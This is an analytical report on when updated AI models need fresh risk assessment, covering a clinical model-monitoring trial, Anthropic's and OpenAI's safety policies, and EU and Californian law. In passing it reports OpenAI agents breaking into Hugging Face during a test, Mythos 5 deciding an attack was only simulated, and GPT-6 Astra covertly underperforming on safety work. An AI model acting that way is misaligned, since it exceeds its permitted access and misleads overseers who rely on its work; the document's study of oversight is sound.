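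The drift score can also completely miss concept drift, a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, if doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, patients with the same measurements may receive a different diagnosis, but the 34 distributions stay the same and the score remains at zero. The alarm's sensitivity checks may detect the change, but only once the diagnoses are available. *TRIAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that this information may arrive late and that stable averages can hide drift in vulnerable groups.

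### The brain-tumour trial

In the second trial, a model outlined the core of a brain tumour on MRI scans. The researchers measured its accuracy with the Dice score, which is 0 if the model's outline and the expert's do not overlap and 1 if they match exactly. They set the floor at 0.676, which is 0.05 below the score of a model trained on all the available scans of treated patients. Because surgeons and radiotherapists would act on the outlines, the researchers switched off the two intermediate decisions. A new model had to do better than the last approved one.

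AEGIS rejected the first two models, which had learned from few scans, and approved the next five. By round 7, the Dice score had reached 0.742. By then, the researchers were adding scans from patients who had not yet had surgery, and the score on the Golden set fell to 0.698 by round 12. AEGIS rejected all five models from rounds 8 to 12.

The paper also considers a tolerance of 0.019, with which the outcome would have depended on whether the reference stayed at round 7's score or moved to that of each newly approved model.

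| Round | Dice score | Reference fixed at 0.742 | Moving reference | Result with moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.723 | Approve | 0.742 | Approve |
| 9 | 0.714 | Reject | 0.723 | Approve |
| 10 | 0.706 | Reject | 0.714 | Approve |
| 11 | 0.707 | Reject | 0.706 | Approve |
| 12 | 0.698 | Reject | 0.707 | Approve |

With the moving reference, the model would have lost 0.044 in total, more than twice the tolerance, without reaching the floor. This is better evidence for a fixed reference than the sepsis trial, because the researchers had not designed the decline to produce a particular result.

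Some of the five rejections may have been wrong. The Golden set never changed, which made versions easy to compare, but it contained only treated patients, so it could not show how well a model worked on untreated ones. The score on successive batches of new patients rose from 0.892 in round 7 to 0.931 in round 11. Each batch contained different people, so the later models may not have been better, but a hospital that mostly scans patients before surgery might have preferred one of them.

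The alarm also worked differently in this trial. It went off when a new model scored lower on the latest batch than the previous model had on an earlier one, so a batch of difficult cases could set it off. In round 3 it went off before AEGIS had approved any earlier model, so there was no model in use to protect.

### What the rules leave to people

Afdideh and colleagues stress that their thresholds are illustrative and that a maker must derive its own from a formal analysis of the risks. Their minimum negative predictive value of 0.90 shows why. It requires at least 90% of the patients the model clears to be free of sepsis, but only 8.8% of the patients in the first training set had sepsis, so a model that cleared everybody would pass. The round 10 model would have passed too.

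Somebody also has to decide which trade-offs are acceptable. In round 9, AEGIS approved a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 0.824 and a specificity of 0.856. By the same estimate as before, the model found about 36 more cases in the Golden set than the reference model but more than doubled the false alarms, from around 250 to 530. The tolerance of 0.015 applies only to sensitivity, so the increase in false alarms did not lead to a review, though nurses who had to respond to the extra alerts might have wanted one.

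The rules are weakest on fairness. A low fairness score can lead to conditional approval, but in the published sepsis rules it cannot hold or block a model. During the trial, the gap in sensitivity between age groups or between the sexes reached as much as 0.12 without crossing the fairness threshold or changing any decision, yet an overall fall in sensitivity of just 0.015 is enough to require clinical review. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each of the three age groups probably included only about 120 people with sepsis, but a maker should still have to explain why the smaller overall fall needs clinical review and the larger gap does not. AEGIS allows makers to add stricter fairness rules but does not require them.

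People have to decide what to do with the models that AEGIS holds. The researchers did not specify who should conduct a clinical review, how long it may take or what evidence would clear a model, and they did not measure how much staff time the system needs. The round 7 reviewer would have to weigh eight missed cases of sepsis against 63 false alarms, then decide whether to release the model, change its cut-off or retrain it without the second hospital's data.

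## Anthropic and OpenAI: when a changed model needs a new risk assessment

AEGIS puts every retrained model through the same checks. Anthropic and OpenAI first decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, because testing a large general-purpose model for severe harms can take weeks. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Both companies set their own rules in voluntary policies that they can change.

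### Anthropic's triggers before 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept two triggers that the company had adopted in October 2024. Staff compared a model with the last one to have had a full assessment, and a new assessment was due if either:

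- the model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute, judging by automated tests in risky subjects; or
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

A model's effective compute has grown by a factor of *K* if it performs as well as the older model would have with *K* times as much computing power for training, even if the gain came from better algorithms. Elicitation means getting more out of an existing model, for example with better prompts or software tools. Anthropic had no precise measure of what elicitation and fine-tuning added, so it used elapsed time to decide when they called for a new assessment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time.

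In a full assessment, Anthropic's staff mapped the ways someone might misuse the model and tested it without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. They aimed to finish within about a month. If they could not show that a model was well below a danger threshold, the company had to act as though the model had crossed it.

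The original interval was three months. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says that the delay improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter deadline had led teams to test often but less thoroughly. This reason is believable, but it also suited a company that had just missed its deadline.

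### Risk Reports every three to six months

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced these triggers with periodic Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, requires a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic had publicly released as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

A report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if the company judges that they pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from automated research or from misalignment, which is when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically.

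A new release does not bring the next Risk Report forward, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of an individual model when it:

- releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public; or
- determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models, in which case it has 30 days.

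The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The 30-day period starts when the company makes its determination, regardless of how long the model has already been in use.

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must present its evidence on what the models can do and how they behave, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk from each threat. It must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also disclose where its safeguards departed from the previous report's description and whether its past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and defends its own plans partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs.

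### What OpenAI's framework covers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no schedule for reassessing models. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger and requires safeguards during development as well. In cybersecurity, a High model might automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

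OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless the company has dealt with the risks in an earlier Safeguards Report.

| Change | When the framework applies |
|---|---|
| New frontier model for outside users | Always |
| New agent, including one for internal use | If it substantially advances what AI can do |
| New conditions, such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning | If the existing reports no longer reasonably apply |
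| Incremental update, or a smaller model distilled from a larger one | If its capabilities have increased unexpectedly and significantly |

For every covered model, staff run automated tests with warning levels set in advance. To try to match what a determined attacker could achieve, they test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best software tools available. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model is above or below a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It considers all the evidence, not just the test scores.

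In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its duties under California law and the EU Code of Practice in a separate document, but still called the framework the foundation of its approach. It has since promised to revise the framework.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Two events prompted that promise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what the model could do. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

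OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and expected staff to pause any activity that set off a top-level alert unless they could identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level.

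The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, before the designation was final, the company continued the Astra work that met its new security requirements and paused much of the rest. It is debatable whether this complied with the rule. The threshold did affect what OpenAI did, but the Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much.

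Both dangers appeared before release, so a review at release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

### Who conducts the review

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Staff, who compile reports on capabilities and safeguards |
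| Who advises | Other employees and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| What the board does | Receives the report after approval | Oversees the process through a committee and can reverse a decision |
| When outside review is compulsory | In limited cases | Never, though OpenAI may invite it |

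At both companies, the chief executive makes the decision or names the person who does. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. They can act without waiting for the group's advice, and OpenAI's framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

Anthropic's chief executive and officer have the final say unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with rivals. They then need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors. The trust can also ask for an outside review, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

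Otherwise, Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the conclusions. The reviewers get the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must not have a financial interest in the company. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes future reviews will finish before the decision.

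Anthropic has gone further than this minimum in practice. For a pilot report in 2025, it let an internal stress-testing team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the passages removed from the public version and comment on whether the removals were justified (Anthropic, 2025). METR then examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report, again with access to unpublished material. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The reviewers were evidently free to disagree in public, but Anthropic's policy does not require it to change its plans when they do.

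### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, 186 pages long, on August 14. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It kept its rating for automated research at low, but with less confidence, because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. Once models score near the top of a test, further improvement barely changes the score, so a trigger based on the score stops working.

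The report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic does not plan to release. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A policy that covered only releases would not have required Anthropic to assess Model 2.

The most serious failure in the report was that a safeguard against biological weapons did not cover conversations with contractors. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check conversations, to block help with these weapons, and first released models with this protection in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on contractor exchanges until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the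 gap when it published its February Risk Report, and it later changed that report's verdict on chemical and biological weapons to a worse one.

No capability trigger would have caught this, because the gap did not depend on a change in the models. Someone had to check whether the safeguard was running where the company thought it was. Anthropic did at least have to disclose the failure in its periodic report, though the public learned of it about four months after the company had turned the filters on. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of information it did not have to.

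He was less happy with the coverage date of July 15, a month before publication. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that this was before the release of Opus 5. July 15 was also eight days before Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own evaluations for security incidents. The company found that the earliest incident had happened in April and gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.

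A Risk Report may include events after its coverage date, but Anthropic does not promise complete information about them. The search started two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Neither company's policy lists a rival's accident as a trigger for review, but adding it would be sensible because companies that build similar models in similar ways are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

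### Fixed thresholds or periodic reports

A company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would oblige the company to buy expensive security or delay a product. Staff can reach that conclusion without lying, by choosing the more favourable reading of an ambiguous test or asking for one more experiment. A report due every six months regardless of the results removes some of that temptation.

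Anthropic faced this ambiguity with Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it could publish the analysis without first settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

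Version 3 of the policy also changed what happens after a review. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures in place, it had to withdraw the model. Under version 3.4, it explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the explanation is good enough. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It now promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It may delay in others, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that it had done so with its next model.

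Critics object that a flexible policy commits a company to very little. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made this complaint in 2025, noting that the framework did not state how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. The same objection applies to much of Anthropic's current policy. There are good reasons to publish regular reports, but they do not justify weaker consequences. Anthropic could publish a report every six months and still promise to withdraw a model if the report did not show that the model was safe.

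Anthropic also has the problem of undeclared thresholds. It must get outside review of a heavily redacted report only if it concludes that a model is "highly capable". To meet that definition, either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

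In July 2026, Anthropic specified that a steady pace of progress would not meet its threshold, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. But the company had now revised this definition twice in four months, and its tests were becoming less informative in the same period. A rule that outside reviewers could invoke themselves would be more convincing.

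OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that fixed thresholds can work, at least when the signs of risk are dramatic and the company has just had an accident. OpenAI declared that it might have reached its highest threshold, even though saying so was expensive and embarrassing.

### A model that improves a little every week

Suppose a developer makes small weekly updates to a model, and its effective compute grows at a constant rate. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the gains add up because staff compare the model with the last one they fully assessed. The table shows which trigger comes first at three hypothetical growth rates.

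| Weekly growth | Weeks to a fourfold gain | First trigger under version 2.2 | Total gain after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70 | Calendar, at 26 weeks | 1.7-fold |
| 5% | 29 | Calendar, at 26 weeks | 3.6-fold |
| 10% | 15 | Compute, at 15 weeks | 11.9-fold |

The compute trigger comes first only if growth exceeds about 5.5% a week. At slower rates, the calendar guarantees an assessment.

Version 3.4 also sets a schedule for Risk Reports, so the weekly model will eventually appear in one. A model version released just after one coverage date could wait about seven months, with up to 30 days until that report comes out and another six months until the next. At 5% a week, effective compute would grow 4.3-fold in that time.

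The separate analysis of individual models is meant to cover such gaps, but its baseline can move. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has analysed in public, and a system card counts as a public analysis. If the company published a short card with each weekly update, every version would be only slightly more capable than the last one with a card, and the updates might never trigger a new analysis. Feng and colleagues found this problem, called bio-creep, when they compared each medical model with its predecessor. Without the cards, Anthropic would keep comparing new versions with the models in its last Risk Report, and the accumulated gains could eventually trigger an analysis. Anthropic could fix this by comparing each version with the last model that had a full assessment, as it used to.

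OpenAI's framework has a different weakness. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test with a warning level of 60%, and gains half a point with each weekly update. It will reach the warning level after 40 updates, none of which brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase. The general rule should still cover the later updates, because by then they have a plausible chance of crossing the threshold. But OpenAI requires the automated tests only for models that it has already decided to cover. Unless staff also test the other updates, they may not know how close the model has come.

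OpenAI may well do this already, and its system card for the August 2026 ChatGPT update shows that it assesses some incremental releases. Running the automated tests on every update and scheduling a deep dive at least twice a year would close the gap. This might be practical, since OpenAI designed those tests for frequent releases.

Both companies would have more trouble with a model whose refusals weaken while its capabilities stay the same, like Barez's CodeBot. OpenAI's capability tests use a version that rarely refuses, so they cannot detect the change. The framework does provide for a review in this case, but only after OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working.

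### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees do most of this reviewing, and they can lose their jobs. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

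The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work that OpenAI wanted done. But even a justified dismissal can make the remaining reviewers more cautious if they are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing without specifying what the testers may see. Anthropic's policy is clearer because it entitles reviewers to the full report in any compulsory review, so access does not depend on an individual employee's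 judgement.

OpenAI had already faced questions about its internal reviewers that summer. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

Both companies have procedures for employees who think their employer is breaking its own policy. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, offers at least one recipient for them who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns. It also shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so that people outside the small group who wrote it can spot omissions. Until July 2026, the policy required Anthropic to share it with all staff who had regular clearance. Anthropic narrowed the requirement to protect highly sensitive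 information as the company grew.

Anthropic also plans to have AI systems search the records of its development work for security threats and misconduct, including misconduct by other AI systems. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This finding limits how much of its review work either company can hand to models.

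## European and Californian law: when an updated system counts as a new one

Anthropic and OpenAI can change their own policies on when an updated model needs a new assessment. The European Union and California have passed laws on the same question, but these laws usually leave the companies to judge whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet their duties. California's SB 53 applies to developers of very large models.

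### Substantial modification

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself. If somebody later makes a "substantial modification", the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is substantial if:

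- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment; and
- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Whoever makes the modification becomes the provider of the new system, so a customer who reconfigures a product can take on its maker's duties.

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a retailer's recruitment software. The paper belongs to a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition. In his example, the vendor assessed the software for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose existing staff for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify:

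| Change | Why it might count |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises | It affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the last 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people get through, though the code and training data are the same |
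| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change significantly |

Schnurr thinks routine changes should normally stay outside the definition, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. But routine retraining can still do a lot of harm, as Wu and colleagues found when models retrained on one hospital's X-rays became much worse at reading another's. A new assessment also need not repeat every test, since EU product guidance lets a company reuse tests of anything the change does not affect.

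### Changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change plans, but the Act specifies a plan's contents in less detail.

This gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly. A promise that the software "will improve with use" would cover almost any change, and an assessor could not test it. A useful description would set limits, such as a minimum accuracy and a maximum gap between men and women. In Schnurr's reading, changes must in any case stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

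A planned change can also cause problems in a system that nobody has modified. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under its plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives scores that differ from those its maker tested it with, and may work less well. Judged separately, neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

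Defining changes beforehand helps only with those a provider can foresee. OpenAI, for example, would never have listed goblins in a plan. A limit on a measured result such as accuracy can still catch a fault nobody predicted, because accuracy falls whatever the cause, but it will not catch a new behaviour that nobody measures.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would bring its rules for medical devices closer to the US system. A manufacturer could agree on a change control plan with its notified body, the independent organisation that certifies the device, and then make the planned changes without further approval. The reform would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products listed there. Article 43(4) would then no longer cover medical devices, and the rules for planned changes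 would have to come from device law.

### Feedback loops and monitoring

Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. If the recruitment software rarely shortlists older applicants, the retailer hires few of them. The next round of training then includes few examples of older people doing the job well, and the software becomes even less likely to shortlist them. Adding a random selection of other applicants to the shortlist would provide some of the missing evidence. The Act leaves the choice of remedy to the developer and does not define how much bias may remain.

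Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lives. They must follow a written monitoring plan, collect and analyse performance data, and check that the system still complies with the Act. This could reveal gradual decline that US injury reports miss, but only if the provider can get reliable data on outcomes. That is difficult in hiring, for example, because a recruiter never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

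### Which duties apply now

Companies do not yet have to meet the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
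| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most of the Act's other rules |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus did not postpone the section that contains Article 43, but the article has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply. The Omnibus rewrote the article's third paragraph but did not change the exception for learning systems. It also moved machinery to Section B, while medical devices stayed in Section A.

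Companies are still waiting for much of the detail. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which leaves providers of recruitment software three months to use it. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June.

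A high-risk system gets a grace period if it is already on the market when providers' duties for such systems begin. The grace period ends if the provider makes a significant change to the system's design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to describe later updates as minor. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a change to the design, since it changes the weights but may leave the architecture and training method the same.

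### The Code of Practice: tests before and after release

Providers of general-purpose models now have their own duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Following the Code is one way to comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

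The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. The chapter requires every signatory to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

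Signatories to the Code must run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life. Each company chooses these points, such as a date, an amount of training compute or access to new tools, and justifies its choice in its safety framework. The tests can be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the tests, incidents or monitoring after release give cause for concern, the company must investigate more broadly or in more depth, or carry out a full assessment.

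Every model needs a full assessment before release, in four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one, with model evaluations and estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The company then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. In it, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions arises, the company has to update the report.

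### When a Model Report needs an update

More generally, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the risks. Besides the conditions in the report itself, the Code's examples are:

- a material change in what the model can do, how it tends to behave or what it has access to, for instance through further post-training or new tools;
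- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate, or much better ways of testing.

The Code covers incidents involving similar models, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's own policies do not. It also covers changes in behaviour, so a model like Barez's CodeBot could need a new assessment.

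If the company causes the change deliberately, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" amount of time to finish them. The company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

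OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how much depends on the word "materially". The update was deliberate, involved further post-training and changed how the model behaved. But OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle, which gives a company little reason to begin a full assessment. It is also uncertain whether flattery would count as a systemic risk, although the Code includes public mental health among the areas companies must consider.

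### Outside evaluators and the exemption for similar models

In a full assessment, both the company's staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators must be financially independent of the company, which must give them enough access, information and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A company that searches early and still finds nobody qualified may go ahead without outside evaluators, but must take the extra uncertainty into account. After release, the company must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow the agreed rules.

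The company can skip these outside tests for a "similarly safe or safer" model. It compares the model with a safe reference model, which has normally completed a full assessment. The new model qualifies for a given risk if:

- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm;
- it scores no higher on short tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk; and
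- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This saves work on a small update, but if each exempt version could become the reference model for the next, small increases in risk could build up, as in bio-creep. The Code's wording suggests a fixed reference, because a version that skipped parts of the assessment has not completed it in full, but it does not explicitly rule out using an exempt version as the reference.

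The Code also addresses who inside a company is responsible. A company can comply by, for example, having a board committee oversee the process and putting an executive who does not run research or products in charge of monitoring risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment that most needs clarification.

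### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore cross the threshold after about a year of weekly updates that each used 2 × 10²³ operations.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators.

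SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not define "substantially modified", and each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. The law does not require the state to approve a release or an outside evaluator to test the model.

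### A chat model updated every week

A hypothetical large company trained a chat model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and updates the model's weights every Monday using feedback from users. The company also sells recruitment software built on the model.

| Rules | When a Monday update counts as new | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, for the recruitment software, from December 2027 | It goes beyond the planned changes and affects compliance or purpose | Complete a new conformity assessment |
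| Code of Practice, for the chat model | It materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Finish a full assessment and update the report before release |
| SB 53, for the chat model | It meets the company's own definition of a substantial modification | Publish a transparency report by the time of release |

Suppose the company's documentation for the recruitment software allows weekly retraining as long as shortlisting rates for men and women stay within three percentage points of each other. An update that produces a four-point gap falls outside the plan. If an update keeps the gap at two points but begins to favour applicants from wealthy districts, it is harder to classify, because the company planned the retraining and stayed within its stated limit but did not foresee this result.

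Under the Code, a material update to the chat model could not go out the same week. If the evaluation took 20 business days, the company could still release a version every Monday by testing several in parallel, but each would reach users at least four weeks late. The model would then be learning from feedback on much older versions, which Cursor found makes training harder. If the company judges every update immaterial, it can release 26 versions between six-monthly reports with only the lighter tests, so it has a strong incentive to reach that judgement.

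The result also depends on which version is used for comparison. Suppose the chat model helped with 20 out of 1,000 harmful hacking requests at the time of the last Model Report, and each weekly update adds one more. A test of 1,000 requests could not distinguish one week's change from chance. After 26 updates the model would help with 46, and a comparison with the version in the report would probably reveal the increase. The Code points towards that comparison, since the question is whether the case made in the report still holds. SB 53 lets the company choose the baseline, so it could compare each version with the previous week's and never find a substantial modification.

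The AI Act uses the initial assessment as its baseline but does not specify whether minor changes can add up to a substantial one. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments of the accumulated changes, but notes that these would add work. For software that changes every week, the reassessments would be worth the extra work.

It is also unclear when an update counts as released. A company that first shows a new version to 5% of users in an A/B test could call this research or deployment. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. Providers of high-risk systems can run such tests under a special procedure with registration and informed consent, but general-purpose models have no equivalent. SB 53 does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, and this exclusion might cover an A/B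 test even though the users are ordinary customers.

### Laws built on versions

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that continual learning could undermine laws that treat a model as a finished product. The computing power used in training would be a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model kept gaining new ones in use. If every user's copy learned separately, there could be at least as many models to regulate as users.

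The Monday model is an easier case, because everyone gets the same weights and the company can test each version. The legal difficulty is deciding which versions should get a full review. When each person has a separate copy, even the Code's broad definition of a model may not help. The definition covers the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used. One person's copy may be neither, and the company may not know that the copy has become dangerous.

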